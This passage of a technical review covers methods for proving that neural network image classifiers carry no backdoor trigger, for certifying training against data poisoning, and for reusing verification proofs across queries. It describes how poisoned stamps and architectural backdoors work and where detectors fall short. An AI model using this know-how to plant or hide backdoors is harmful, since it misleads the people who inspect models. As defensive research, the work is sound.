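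The first experiment left out the sequential test. For each network and each of the ten target labels, the method used the first 100 test images as a single set, excluding those that the network misclassified or already assigned to the target. In 455 of the 510 cases (89%), including all 60 for the six larger networks, it proved that no 3-by-3 trigger worked on every image in the set.

Proving that a set of 100 images is safe is much weaker evidence against a trigger than it may seem, because the set counts as safe even if the trigger fails on only one image. A trigger with a 99% success rate would fail on at least one of 100 random images 63% of the time.

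The average time per label ranged from 14 seconds to just under 6 hours for the small networks, and was almost 4 hours for the network with 1,024 neurons per layer. Tanh networks took about ten times as long as the others because the method proved fewer of their sets safe and so had to examine more images at more positions.

The second experiment ran the full sequential test on six of the small networks. The table shows the average time per label for two ReLU networks. The required shares and the minimum number of rounds follow from the formulas above, with the same error settings.

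| Images per round | Success rate to exclude | Share of rounds that must be safe | Fewest rounds | Time, 3 layers of 10 neurons | Time, 5 layers of 50 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | over 41% | 95 | 32 minutes | 5 h 42 min |
| 10 | 90% | over 65% | 150 | 47 minutes | 8 h 14 min |
| 5 | 80% | over 67% | 155 | 56 minutes | 9 h 12 min |
| 10 | 80% | over 89% | 206 | 69 minutes | 10 h (time limit) |

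The first setting gave the best results. Three of the six networks passed for all ten labels, and a fourth passed for nine. The larger tanh network reached the 10-hour limit under all four settings.

The number of images per round is a compromise. With a single image, the method would nearly always find a trigger, because changing nine pixels is often enough to fool a network on one image. Larger sets are easier to prove safe, but a larger share of them must be safe for the network to pass. For one sigmoid network, ten images worked better than five when the success rate to exclude was 80%. In most other cases, the extra rounds added more time than the easier proofs saved.

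When the rate was 80%, the method also found working triggers for labels 2 and 5 in a tanh network that nobody had poisoned. Pham and Sun suggest that these are universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes that fool an unpoisoned network on most images.

### Results on poisoned networks

To test the search for triggers, Pham and Sun trained another 45 small networks on poisoned data, with a white 3-by-3 square as the trigger and a random target class for each network. The method found a trigger in 33 of them, in 50 seconds on average, and each time it was exactly the white square they had used.

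They did not run the search on the other 12 networks because the poisoning had failed. Some of these networks assigned every image to the target class, and in the rest the square had a success rate below 80%. The method therefore found a trigger in every network with a working backdoor.

However, Pham and Sun ran the search only on images on which the white square was known to work, and an inspector who doesn't know the trigger can't select images this way. A trigger with an 80% success rate would still work on all five images in about a third of random sets, but the experiment doesn't measure how often the search would succeed with randomly chosen images.

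### Which triggers the proof covers

The proof covers only a fixed stamp of a given shape, but Pham and Sun explain how to adapt it to some other attacks. If a backdoor affects only one class, for example by making the network mistake Bob for Alice, the inspector can restrict the test to images of that class. If the attacker blends the trigger into the image instead of replacing pixels, the constraints need only a small change, provided the inspector knows how strong the blend is.

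For a trigger of unknown shape, Pham and Sun advise choosing a square large enough to contain it, and state that the method remains sound. The method is sound when a single image rules out each position, because the proof then covers every combination of values inside the square, but it can be unsound when the proof depends on joining images.

Suppose a square contains two pixels, p and q, and the trigger changes only p. Pixel q keeps its original value, which is 0 in one image and 1 in another. A network could respond to p = 1 on both images, but only if q is unchanged. Setting p to 1 then works on both images, but no single pair of values for p and q does, so the joined constraints would wrongly rule out this trigger. To cover smaller triggers, an inspector has to let the unchanged pixels differ between images or check each smaller shape separately.

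Some triggers don't fit in a fixed square. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that certified robustness doesn't protect against physical or semantic backdoors that don't act like one fixed change to the image. A physical trigger might be an object that appears at different sizes and angles, while a semantic one is a natural feature of the scene. Filters and reflections that alter the whole image are also difficult for Pham and Sun's method, because the bounds become too loose when every pixel can change. In a language model, the trigger may be a phrase, which requires different methods.

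A larger trigger isn't always evidence of a fault. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* notes that adding a horizontal line to the top of a handwritten 1 should change the network's answer, because the result looks like a 7. With a large enough patch, an attacker could paint a new digit, so even a perfect classifier would fail the test.

Image size and network size also limit the test. A 3-by-3 square has 49,284 positions in a 224-by-224 image, 73 times as many as in an MNIST image. The largest network that passed the sequential test has only about 50,000 parameters. Today's verifiers can settle single queries about far larger networks, but for a 224-by-224 image this test needs tens of thousands of position checks for every target label.

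### Related proofs for finished networks

*VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) presents a similar check, developed at about the same time. The inspector sets k, the largest number of images on which a trigger may fail and still count as a backdoor. The algorithm uses an existing verifier to find pixel values that produce the target label on one image, then tries those values on the others. If they fail on more than k images, it rules out that exact combination and searches again. If k + 1 images have no working values for any position or label, every trigger of that size fails on more than k images, so the network has no backdoor of that size.

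The algorithm forbids one combination of pixel values at a time. Nine pixels have so many possible combinations that this barely reduces the number left, so many searches can end only by timing out. As published, the algorithm treats a timeout on an image as if the verifier had proved that no trigger exists. A result of "poisoning free" is therefore a proof only if no search timed out.

The verifier took 5,108 seconds to find a trigger in a poisoned traffic-sign classifier with about 140,000 parameters. The trigger sent more than 30% of test images to the target class, and 60% on a larger network trained on the same poisoned data. This suggests that an inspector who has the training data could train a small network on it, search that network for triggers, and try them on the large one. But failing to find a trigger in the small network would not prove that the large one has none.

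Sun and colleagues also found a trigger in clean digit classifiers, with success rates of 57.3% and 68.2% on two networks. Both are higher than the 30% success rate on the poisoned traffic-sign classifier.

Few researchers have extended this line of work since 2022. The closest successor is *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which considers adding the same pattern to every image, changing no pixel by more than ε. Its method covers faint patterns spread over the whole image, which Pham and Sun's method handles poorly, but not an opaque square that replaces nine pixels.

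Zeng and colleagues calculate how low a network's accuracy on a batch of images could fall if the same change were made to every image. Suppose an attacker can fool a network on one image only by brightening a certain pixel and on another only by darkening it. A verifier that checks the images separately finds that both are vulnerable and can guarantee only 0% accuracy. No single change fools the network on both images, so the true worst case is 50%.

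To use this fact, the method first computes linear bounds on the scores in terms of the shared change. A second program then searches for the change that leaves the fewest images with a provably correct answer. This program needs one yes-or-no variable per image and class, so 100 images with ten classes require 1,000 variables, however large the network is. An exact encoding of the whole network would need a number of these variables proportional to the number of neurons.

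The result applies to the batch, but a statistical bound extends it to other images from the same source. At 95% confidence, the inspector subtracts about 13 percentage points from the guaranteed accuracy for a batch of 100 images, or about 4 points for 1,000. If the method guarantees 90% accuracy on 1,000 images, no shared change of that size should cause errors on more than about 14% of new images.

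Two other papers address related problems. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) is about training networks to resist the same change applied to many inputs. *CBD* (2023) offers a detector that is guaranteed to catch a backdoor only if its trigger is strong enough.

### Why excluding triggers is harder than proving robustness

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) showed that the general problem is harder than ordinary verification. Verifying robustness means checking that the network gives the right answer for every input in a region. A backdoor check must consider possible triggers as well as inputs, because it has to determine whether any one trigger produces the target class for every input in the region.

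Wurm proved that this places the problem one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly difficult classes of problems. The proof assumes that each trigger pixel takes one of a finite number of values, as in a digital image. No method can solve every case with only a polynomial number of robustness queries, unless the upper levels of the hierarchy turn out to be the same, which most experts doubt.

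Pham and Sun avoid the extra level by replacing "every input in a region" with a short list of images. Anyone can check a proposed trigger on five images by running the network five times. However, the proof covers only those five images, so they need a statistical test to draw any conclusions about the success rate.

Wurm also shows that a search that treats pixel values as continuous can find triggers an attacker couldn't use. Suppose a network outputs the target class when a certain pixel is mid-grey, but never when it is black or white. If the attacker can print only in black and white, this network has no usable trigger, yet a search over all values between 0 and 1 will find the grey one. Wurm suggests this may help explain why some search methods report triggers that nobody planted. A proof that no trigger exists over continuous values remains valid, because it covers every shade a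 real image can contain.

### Searching for triggers without a proof

Most backdoor detectors search for a trigger without trying to prove that none exists. Neural Cleanse, an early example, looks for the smallest change that makes the network assign images to a given class, and repeats this for each class. Sun and colleagues explain that the method assumes a backdoor's target class needs a much smaller change than the others. A class that needs an unusually small change is therefore suspicious.

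*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for triggers that an inspector can run with only query access and a few clean images. The inspector chooses a general type of trigger, such as a patch, a blended pattern, a colour filter or a slight warping of the image. The program starts with a random trigger of that type and repeatedly makes small changes to it, for example to the colour of a pixel or the position of the patch.

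The success rate alone would be a poor guide for this search, because most small improvements don't change the network's answer on any image and so leave the rate the same. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version of the success rate that also rises when the network comes closer to the target answer.

The program always keeps a change that improves this measure and sometimes keeps one that worsens it, though less often as the search goes on. This technique, called simulated annealing, helps the program move on from triggers that no single small change can improve but that are far from the best.

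Popovic and colleagues report almost perfect detection across a range of attacks, and their method handles filters and warps that Pham and Sun's can't. But failing to find a trigger doesn't show that the network has none. A 28-by-28 greyscale image has about 3 × 10²⁴ possible 3-by-3 triggers, counting every position and 256 brightness levels per pixel, and any practical search tries only a tiny fraction of them.

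Searches also depend on assumptions about where the backdoor is. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes attacks that add a hidden branch to the network's structure instead of changing its parameters. In one experiment it cites, such a backdoor kept a 96.2% success rate after complete retraining on clean data, while an ordinary one fell below 2%. The paper notes that methods for reconstructing triggers rarely address these attacks, and that formal verification is promising but doesn't yet scale well.

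### Certifying the training process

Another approach limits what poisoned data can do during training. The resulting guarantee depends on the training data and procedure, so it is useful to whoever trains the network but not to an inspector who receives only the finished version. It also shows only that a limited attack could not have changed the prediction for a particular image, which does not prove that the network has no trigger.

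Many of these methods use randomized smoothing. In the simplest form, the user makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the input only slightly alters the distribution of noisy copies, so if one answer leads by a wide enough margin, no sufficiently small change can make another answer the most common.

*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends this to backdoors by treating training and prediction as a single function and adding noise to both the training data and the test image. According to Pham and Sun, it worked only on a very simple task, where it could certify a two-layer network with two classes against two-pixel triggers, with every pixel rounded to black or white. *RAB* (2020) also smooths the training process, and provided the first certified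 results on a wider range of models and on three image collections, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette.

Deep Partition Aggregation gets a similar guarantee by dividing the training data into parts, say 100, and training a separate network on each. The prediction is the class that gets the most votes from these networks. Changing one training example can affect only the network trained on it, and so at most one vote. If a class wins by 70 votes to 20, an attacker who changes 24 examples can switch at most 24 votes, and the class still wins by 46 to 44.

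This protects only against changes to the training data, but a backdoor attack also puts a trigger in the test image. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines protection against both. It uses tools from differential privacy, a field that measures how much one person's data can influence a result.

As an example, suppose the 100 networks vote on noisy copies of a test image, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and one class gets 90% of the votes. The attacker changes 10 training examples and also moves the test image by a distance of σ/2:

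- In the worst case, the 10 affected networks all voted for the winning class and now vote against it. This leaves 80 of the other 90 votes for the winner, or 88.9%.
- Moving the image can reduce that share to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.889) − 0.5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 76.4%.
- The winner therefore keeps at least 0.764 × 90, or about 69 of the 100 votes, and the prediction doesn't change.

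The same framework covers DP-SGD, a training method that limits the influence of each example and adds noise to every update. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 produced joint guarantees against poisoned training data and altered test images. But certifying DP-SGD requires training many models, and stronger guarantees can make the networks less accurate.

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) avoids randomness by applying interval calculations to the whole training process. Each pixel of the training data becomes an interval that contains every value the attacker could have given it, so each parameter becomes an interval too. Suppose a parameter starts at 1 and the training program subtracts 0.1 times a gradient, the number used to adjust the parameter. If poisoned data could put the gradient anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2, the new parameter lies between 0.88 and 0.92. The next step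 starts from this interval, which makes the next gradient uncertain as well.

After training, the intervals contain every network the attacker could have produced. If all of them give the same answer on a test image and its permitted variations, the certificate holds with certainty. But training involves so many steps that the intervals can become too wide to prove anything. Lorenz and colleagues also consider only slight changes to the pixels of the training images, with the labels left intact. Their certificate therefore doesn't cover the usual backdoor attack, in which the attacker stamps a visible square on some training images and changes their labels.

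## Using the proof for one input to settle another

Moving a patch by one pixel barely changes the calculation a verifier has to do, but a verifier that treats every query separately still starts again from the first layer. Proof sharing avoids some of this repetition by storing an abstract state from the middle of a finished proof. If a later query produces a state that lies inside the stored one, the rest of the old proof also covers the new query.

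Sprecher, Fischer and colleagues introduced the idea in *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021). They first called it proof transfer, then renamed it proof sharing in a revised version of the paper.

### Stopping a proof halfway

The method needs at least one template, an abstract state at a middle layer k from which the verifier has already proved that the desired class wins. For each new query, the verifier takes these steps:

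1. It pushes the input region through the first k layers to get an abstract state S.
2. It checks whether S lies entirely inside one of the templates. This is subsumption.
3. If S does, the verifier reports the property as proved and stops.
4. If S doesn't, the verifier continues from S through the remaining layers, as it would have done without templates.

In the small network from the first section, the hidden layer can serve as layer k. The template is the box calculated earlier for x1 and x2 in [0.4, 0.6], with h1 in [0.8, 1.2] and h2 in [0, 0.2]. Every point in this box makes class A win.

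In a different image, (0.4, 0.6), the first pixel stays fixed and the second can vary by up to 0.2, so the new region has x1 = 0.4 and x2 in [0.4, 0.8]. It isn't inside the first region, because x2 can exceed 0.6. But x1 + x2 lies in [0.8, 1.2] and x1 − x2 is never positive, so h1 lies in [0.8, 1.2] and h2 is 0. These values are inside the template, so A wins throughout the new region and the verifier doesn't need to calculate any scores.

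The saving is tiny here, because only one layer remains after the hidden one. In a network with seven layers, a match at the second layer saves the work on the remaining five.

### Why a match is a proof

Because the verifier is sound, the values that any input z in the new region produces at layer k lie inside S. S lies inside the template, so these values do too. The verifier has already proved that every point in the template leads to the desired class, so the network assigns z to that class.

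This argument doesn't depend on how the template was chosen. Engineers can guess which templates will match many queries, as long as they prove each one before using it. Matching a template that is unproved, or that was proved with an unsound verifier, doesn't settle the query.

A failed match doesn't show whether the property holds. S may extend beyond every template even though the network assigns the desired class throughout the region. The verifier therefore continues from S, so sharing need not lose any proofs. According to Sprecher and colleagues, this requires that running the verifier to layer k and restarting it from S give the same result as one uninterrupted run. All the verifiers they consider meet this condition because they compute each layer's state only from the states of earlier layers. If a verifier doesn't meet it, the user can rerun unmatched queries from the input, which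 takes longer but recovers the lost proofs.

If a more precise verifier checks the templates, a match may settle a query that the ordinary verifier would leave as "unknown". Sprecher and colleagues did not see this happen in their experiments.

### Making a template

A useful template is large, so that many states fit inside it, but every point in it must still lead to the desired class. Finding the best possible set of templates is computationally infeasible, because even checking one candidate exactly is an NP-complete problem. Sprecher and colleagues therefore use a shortcut that starts from a single image:

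1. Let every pixel vary by up to ε, and use binary search to find the largest ε for which the verifier can prove the property.
2. Take the zonotope that this proof produced at layer k and draw the smallest box around it.
3. If the verifier can't prove the property for the box, shrink the box towards its centre, using a second binary search to find the largest size that works.

For the image (0.5, 0.5) in the small network, the zonotope calculation guarantees a margin of 0.8 − 4ε. A binary search between 0 and 0.5 fails at 0.25, succeeds at 0.125 and 0.1875, fails at 0.21875, and closes in on 0.2. Just below that value, the zonotope at the hidden layer is approximately:

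- h1 = 1 + 0.2·e1 + 0.2·e2
- h2 = 0.1 + 0.1·e1 − 0.1·e2 + 0.1·e3

Each noise term lies between −1 and 1, so adding up the sizes of the coefficients gives the box. It has h1 within 0.4 of 1 and h2 within 0.3 of 0.1, which means [0.6, 1.4] and [−0.2, 0.4]. (The real h2 is never negative. The negative values come from the approximation.)

In this box, score A may be as low as 0.6 and score B as high as 1, so the proof fails. Unlike the zonotope, the box doesn't keep the noise terms that h1 and h2 share. Shrinking the box to a fraction β of its size gives a margin of 0.6 − β, so the proof succeeds for any β below 0.6. Taking β just below 0.6 gives a template of roughly h1 in [0.76, 1.24] and h2 in [−0.08, 0.28]. This template also contains the state of the region around (0.4, 0.6).

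Enclosing the zonotope in a box loses precision but makes step 2 of the matching procedure fast. To check whether a state fits in a box, the verifier finds the state's highest and lowest value for each neuron and compares them with the box's limits, which takes 400 comparisons for a layer of 200 neurons. Checking whether one zonotope lies inside another generally means going through corners or faces, whose number can grow exponentially. With a DeepPoly shape as the template, each check would require solving a linear program. Sprecher and colleagues therefore use zonotopes for the queries and boxes for the templates.

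The binary search may miss the largest provable ε, because a zonotope verifier sometimes fails on one region but succeeds on a larger one. This can make the template smaller than necessary, but it remains valid.

### How often one state contains another

The method is useful only if states often fit inside templates. To test this, Sprecher and colleagues took an MNIST classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, trained to be robust. They picked 1,000 images for which a box verifier could prove that changing every pixel by up to 0.1 never alters the answer. For each image, they placed a 2-by-2 patch of arbitrary pixel values at two random positions.

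No patch region lies inside the region for ε = 0.1, because a patch can turn a black pixel white. But the patch's state lay inside the state for ε = 0.1 in 61.4% of cases after the first layer and in 82.7% after the fifth.

When every pixel of an image may change slightly, a neuron's possible outputs can include all those produced by completely changing a few pixels. For example, suppose a neuron adds up all 784 pixels of an MNIST image. If every pixel may change by 0.1, the sum can change by up to 78.4, while a 2-by-2 patch can change it by at most 4. Real neurons give some pixels much more weight than others, so a patch over heavily weighted pixels may still have the larger effect.

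Sprecher and colleagues suggest two causes for the increase with depth. The verifier's approximations may accumulate, so the states grow and a large state is more likely to contain another. The network may also gradually discard details such as individual pixel values and keep more general features, which brings the states of similar inputs closer together. The researchers present both as conjectures, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. The test conditions were also favourable, since the network was robust and every image already had a provable region.

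Matches are much rarer in convolutional networks, because each neuron in the early layers reads only a few neighbouring pixels. If a neuron adds up nine pixels, changing each by 0.1 moves the sum by at most 0.9, while changing a 2-by-2 patch can move it by 4. In one convolutional network, only 10% of the patch states lay inside the state for ε = 0.1, and 20% for ε = 0.3. Matches become common only in later layers, which combine information from the whole image, but a match there saves little work because most of the verification is already done.

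### Many changes to one image

Proof sharing works best when there are many queries about one image. To prove that no 2-by-2 patch can change the network's answer on an MNIST image, a verifier must check 729 patch positions. It can make one template from the image and compare every position with that template.

Sprecher and colleagues tried this on 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Both networks had seven layers of 200 neurons and were trained with patches. The table shows the share of patch positions that matched a single template at each layer. The last row gives the share that the verifier could prove at all.

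| Template at layer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 85.6% | 27.1% |
| 3 | 94.1% | 33.7% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 34.4% |
| 7 | 95.7% | 34.3% |
| Provable positions | 97.0% | 42.2% |

By the third layer, the template covered about 97% of the provable positions on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. A verifier can also keep templates at two layers and try the second if the first doesn't match.

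Making a separate template for each quarter of the image raised the MNIST match rate only slightly, from 94.1% to 95.0%. The unmatched positions still matter because a patch at any one of them may change the answer. The verifier could prove 97% of the MNIST positions, but it could prove all 729 for only 81 of the 100 images.

Rotations need more templates, because the regions don't all contain the original image. Verifiers usually split a range of angles into small slices and check each one separately. When a range of 40 degrees either way was split into 200 slices, one template matched 38.0% of them. Three templates, each made from a copy of the image rotated to a different angle, matched 58.5%. The verifier could prove 82.1% of the slices.

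### Why match rates vary

Match rates also depend heavily on the training method. Das and colleagues compared six methods on networks of the same size, using 100 images per network and 1,000 queries per image. Each query let between 1 and 30 random pixels take any value. With one template at the second layer of an MNIST network, the match rate was about 80% for a training method called TAPS but below 60% for one called CPD, although both aim to make robustness easier to prove. Ordinary training generally gave lower rates, and on CIFAR-10 the rates were low at every layer.

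In a larger test with 750,000 queries per network, some of which changed 100 pixels or more, the rates ranged from 0% for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network to almost 99% for an MNIST network trained to resist patches.

Das and colleagues attribute much of this variation to unstable neurons, which are those whose intervals cross zero. A template's interval for a neuron contains the intervals of all the queries it covers, so a neuron that is unstable for any of those queries is also unstable for the template.

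Suppose each of 1,000 queries leaves 10 of a layer's 200 neurons unstable. The template needs only 10 unstable neurons if they are the same 10 every time, but it may need all 200 if they differ from query to query. With 200 unstable neurons, the bounds would probably be too loose to prove anything. More templates would reduce the problem, but making and checking them takes time.

The researchers measure this by calculating the share of neurons that are stable in at least a fraction p of the queries. If 150 of the 200 neurons are stable in at least 90% of the queries, the share at p = 0.9 is 75%. This share usually falls quickly in the first layer as p rises, which fits the very low match rates there. It falls more slowly in later layers, where more queries match.

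Neuron stability doesn't fully explain how often queries match. In the early layers of ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, most neurons were stable across the queries, but few queries matched. Two queries can have the same neurons on and still produce quite different ranges of values, and a template has to cover those ranges.

### Templates for images nobody has seen yet

Sharing proofs between images is harder. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the distance from every MNIST test image to its nearest neighbour. Even in the closest pair, at least one pixel differed by 0.33. If each pixel may vary by only 0.1, the regions around two test images never overlap, so any similarity has to emerge inside the network.

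Sprecher and colleagues found that similar images often have overlapping states, but one state rarely contains the other. They compared pairs of images that produce similar values in a middle layer. At the fifth layer, the two states overlapped in at least 90% of the neurons for 88% of these pairs, compared with 1% of random pairs. But one state contained the other in at least 90% of the neurons for only 6% of the similar pairs, and a match requires containment in every neuron.

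Joining the states of similar images works much better. When the researchers joined the states of up to six images into one larger shape, an exact verifier could still prove the property for 97% of the groups in the fully connected network and 94% in the convolutional one. The larger shape also covers the space between those states, where the states of new images may fall.

The method for building templates from training images uses this result. For each digit, it takes six steps:

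1. Compute the state at layer k for every training image whose region the verifier can prove.
2. Sort the states into clusters of about 50, grouping those that are likely to remain provable when joined.
3. Draw the smallest box around each cluster, and keep it if an exact verifier can prove that every point in it leads to the right digit.
4. Merge neighbouring templates, starting with the closest pair, whenever the exact verifier can prove the result.
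5. Keep the templates that cover the most training images, up to 25 per layer.
6. Enlarge each template by 5% in every dimension, up to ten times, for as long as the verifier can still prove it.

If a box fails in step 3 or 4, the program can cut off the part that causes the failure. In the small network, suppose each pixel can vary by up to 0.025 in either direction. The image (0.45, 0.4) then gives h1 in [0.8, 0.9] and h2 in [0, 0.1], and the image (0.75, 0.4) gives h1 in [1.1, 1.2] and h2 in [0.3, 0.4]. Class A has the highest score in both cases.

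The smallest box around the two has h1 in [0.8, 1.2] and h2 in [0, 0.4]. It includes the corner h1 = 0.8, h2 = 0.4, where score B is 1 and score A is only 0.8. Neither image produces values near this corner. The program draws a line from the centre of the box to the corner, then cuts the box at right angles to that line, between the corner and the two original states. For example, it can keep only the points where h2 ≤ h1 − 0.7, which include both states. Score A exceeds score B by at least 0.1 throughout the remaining region.

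The proof for the trimmed box, which researchers call a star, also covers a new image, (0.6, 0.4). With the same variation, h1 lies in [0.95, 1.05] and h2 in [0.15, 0.25]. This state lies inside the star, although it doesn't overlap either of the original two states.

Sprecher and colleagues built templates from the MNIST training images and tried them on the test images, using the third and fourth layers of a network with five layers of 100 neurons. The table shows the share of test images that matched a template.

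| Type of template | Most templates per digit and layer | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 1 | 20.7% | 15.8% |
| Box | 3 | 39.3% | 30.7% |
| Box | 25 | 59.2% | 47.4% |
| Enlarged box | 25 | 60.6% | 49.2% |
| Enlarged star | 25 | 65.2% | 54.5% |

At ε = 0.05, a fixed set of templates settled about six in ten images that were not used to make them. The practical gain was small, because most matches came late in the network and, according to Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, preparing the templates takes several hours. Stars matched more images than boxes did, but the extra time needed to check them cancelled out the benefit. All the results are for handwritten digits, which resemble one another far more than photographs do.

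### Verifying similar images together

An inspector who already has the images doesn't need templates that work on future ones. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen take advantage of this in BaVerLy, a sound and complete verifier. It groups similar images, analyses each one separately up to a middle layer, then completes the proof for the whole group at once.

To find similar images, BaVerLy runs each one through the network and records which neurons are on. If a neuron is on for one image and off for another, it becomes unstable when the verifier combines them, and each unstable neuron can double the work. In the small network, h2 is on for (0.45, 0.4) and off for (0.4, 0.6), so combining them would make h2 unstable. BaVerLy groups images whose on/off patterns differ in the fewest places. Groups are small, with at most four or eight images in the main experiments, and the program learns which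 sizes work best as it runs.

BaVerLy gives the solver one yes-or-no variable per image and requires exactly one of them to be "yes", instead of drawing a box around the group. The solver can therefore look for a counterexample only inside the state of a particular image. With the two images from the star example, the solver never searches the troublesome corner, because that corner lies in neither state.

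If the solver finds a counterexample, the variables show which image it belongs to. The counterexample may not be real, because the state at the middle layer is an approximation. BaVerLy therefore removes that image, checks it separately from the first layer, and resumes the proof for the others. On sets of 100 images of the same class, BaVerLy took less than half as long on average as checking every image separately with the same kind of solver.

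The choice of layer matters. When the researchers instead drew a box around each group at the input, the verifier proved at most two images robust in 10 hours, whereas BaVerLy settled all 98 images in the same set in under 1.5 hours.

BaVerLy also gives a definite answer for every image. On one convolutional network, it proved that 69 of 88 correctly classified images were robust and the other 19 were not. A zonotope verifier, the kind that proof sharing builds on, could prove robustness for only 56 of the 88. Proof sharing would have made those 56 proofs faster but left the other 32 images undecided.

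### What this offers a search for triggers

Pham and Sun's search for triggers checks many neighbouring patch positions on each image, so it seems well suited to templates. Neither they nor Sprecher and colleagues tested the combination, so this is an inference from the two methods.

The two methods use the same input regions but prove different properties. A template proves that the network always predicts the correct class, whereas the search must determine whether one particular trigger makes the network predict the target class for every image in the set.

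The template proves a stronger property, that the correct class wins whatever the patch contains. If an image matches the template, no trigger at that position works on that image for any other target class, so one match on one image rules out the position for the whole set. If a real trigger existed there, the patch's state would include a point that leads to the target class. No valid template contains such a point, so a position with a real trigger can't match.

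Low match rates could matter less because each position needs only one match. If five images each matched a template at a third of the positions, independently of one another, together they would rule out about 87% of the positions. The matches probably wouldn't be independent, because a patch at the edge of an image is easier to rule out than one in the middle.

The inspector could also make templates for a weaker property, such as that 7 always scores higher than 2, even if another digit scores higher than both. This would rule out a trigger for target class 2. Such templates could be larger and match more often, but the inspector would need a separate one for each target class.

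Templates can't replace the second stage of the search, which joins the constraints from several images. To join them, the verifier has to track how the neurons depend on the pixels under the patch, but a box at a middle layer records only the range of each neuron.

In the small network, a box template can fail even when the trigger never works. Suppose the trigger replaces the first pixel of (0.5, 0.5). The previous section showed that B never wins in this case. But h1 ranges over [0.5, 1.5] and h2 over [0, 0.5], so any box that covers both ranges includes the point where both are 0.5. At that point B beats A by 1.2 to 0.5, so no box template could rule out a successful trigger at this position. However, a one-pixel trigger covers half of this image, while a 3-by-3 patch covers about 1% of an MNIST image.

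The greatest uncertainty is how often templates would match on a suspicious network. The highest match rates for patches come from networks that researchers trained to resist patches, which an attacker has no reason to do. On ordinarily trained networks, the results of Das and colleagues suggest that templates may rule out many positions for handwritten digits but few or none for photographs.

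## When reusing proofs saves time

It takes time to make templates and check queries against them, so even a high match rate doesn't guarantee faster verification. Proof sharing cut the running time by about two thirds in some tests but made the verifier slower in others.

### The cost formula

Suppose a verifier has r queries about one image and a network with L layers. Without templates, it pushes every query through all L layers. With templates at layer k, as Fischer and colleagues explain, the running time has four parts:

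- making the templates, which happens once
- pushing each query through the first k layers
- comparing each query with the templates
- pushing the queries that match no template through the other L − k layers

Let ρ be the share of queries that match, and assume that every layer takes equally long. As a fraction of the time without templates, the layers then cost k/L + (1 − ρ)(L − k)/L, which simplifies to 1 − ρ(L − k)/L. Let g be the cost of making the templates and c the cost of comparing one query with them, both measured in complete ordinary proofs. The speed-up is then

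1 / (1 + g/r + c − ρ(L − k)/L).

In a network with seven layers and a template at layer 2, each match saves five sevenths of a proof. If 85.6% of queries match, the saving is 0.856 × 5/7, or 61% of the work, so the verifier is at most 2.57 times faster before counting the overheads g and c. On an MNIST network with these figures, Fischer and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.83.

Their separate timings account for most of the gap. Relative to the total time without templates:

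- The first two layers took 34%, instead of the two sevenths (29%) that the formula assumes.
- Finishing the unmatched queries should have taken about 9%.
- Making the template took about 3%, and comparing queries with it took another 3%.

These add up to about 49%, which would be a speed-up of 2.03. The timings don't explain the remaining difference. Unmatched queries may take longer than average, because a zonotope gains a noise term for every undecided ReLU and the difficult patch positions probably leave more ReLUs undecided.

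The 3% of time spent making the template is small only because it is spread over 729 queries. Making the template takes as long as about 20 ordinary proofs, so at this match rate it saves time overall only after roughly 40 queries.

The table compares the formula with the measured speed-ups for one template at different layers of the same network.

| Template at layer | Match rate | Formula without overheads | Measured |
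|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 1.19 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 85.6% | 2.57 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 94.1% | 2.16 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 95.2% | 1.69 | 1.49 |

Layer 2 gives the best result even though more queries match at later layers, because each match at layer 2 saves more work. Fischer and colleagues also calculated the speed-up, including overheads, if every query matched. It was 1.92 at layer 3 and 1.56 at layer 4, so better templates could add little at those layers. It was 3.75 at layer 1, but hardly any queries match that early.

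### Timings for patches and rotations

Fischer and colleagues timed proof sharing on 100 images from each collection, with DeepZ as the verifier. The patch tests used one template at layer 2 and one at layer 3.

| Task | Match rate | Seconds per image, no templates | With templates | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-by-2 patches, MNIST, 7 layers | 94.1% | 2.14 | 1.11 | 1.9 |
| 2-by-2 patches, MNIST, 9 layers | 93.0% | 2.70 | 1.32 | 2.0 |
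| 2-by-2 patches, CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 33.7% | 3.28 | 2.45 | 1.3 |
| 2-by-2 patches, CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 34.2% | 5.48 | 4.48 | 1.2 |
| Rotation up to 2°, with contrast and brightness changes, 64 queries | 73.1% | 3.06 | 1.87 | 1.6 |
| The same changes, 1,000 queries | 94.9% | 38.50 | 13.38 | 2.9 |
| Rotation up to 40°, 200 queries, three templates | 58.5% | 11.79 | 8.34 | 1.4 |

For 3-by-3 patches, the size in Pham and Sun's trigger search, the speed-ups were about 1.6 on MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10.

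The largest speed-up came from cutting the same range of small rotations and colour changes into more pieces. Smaller pieces match the template more often, and the time spent creating it is spread over more queries. But the total work also grows, so 1,000 queries with a template still took longer than 64 without one. The extra time does produce more proofs. The verifier could settle 95 of the 100 images with the fine division, but only 73 with the coarse one.

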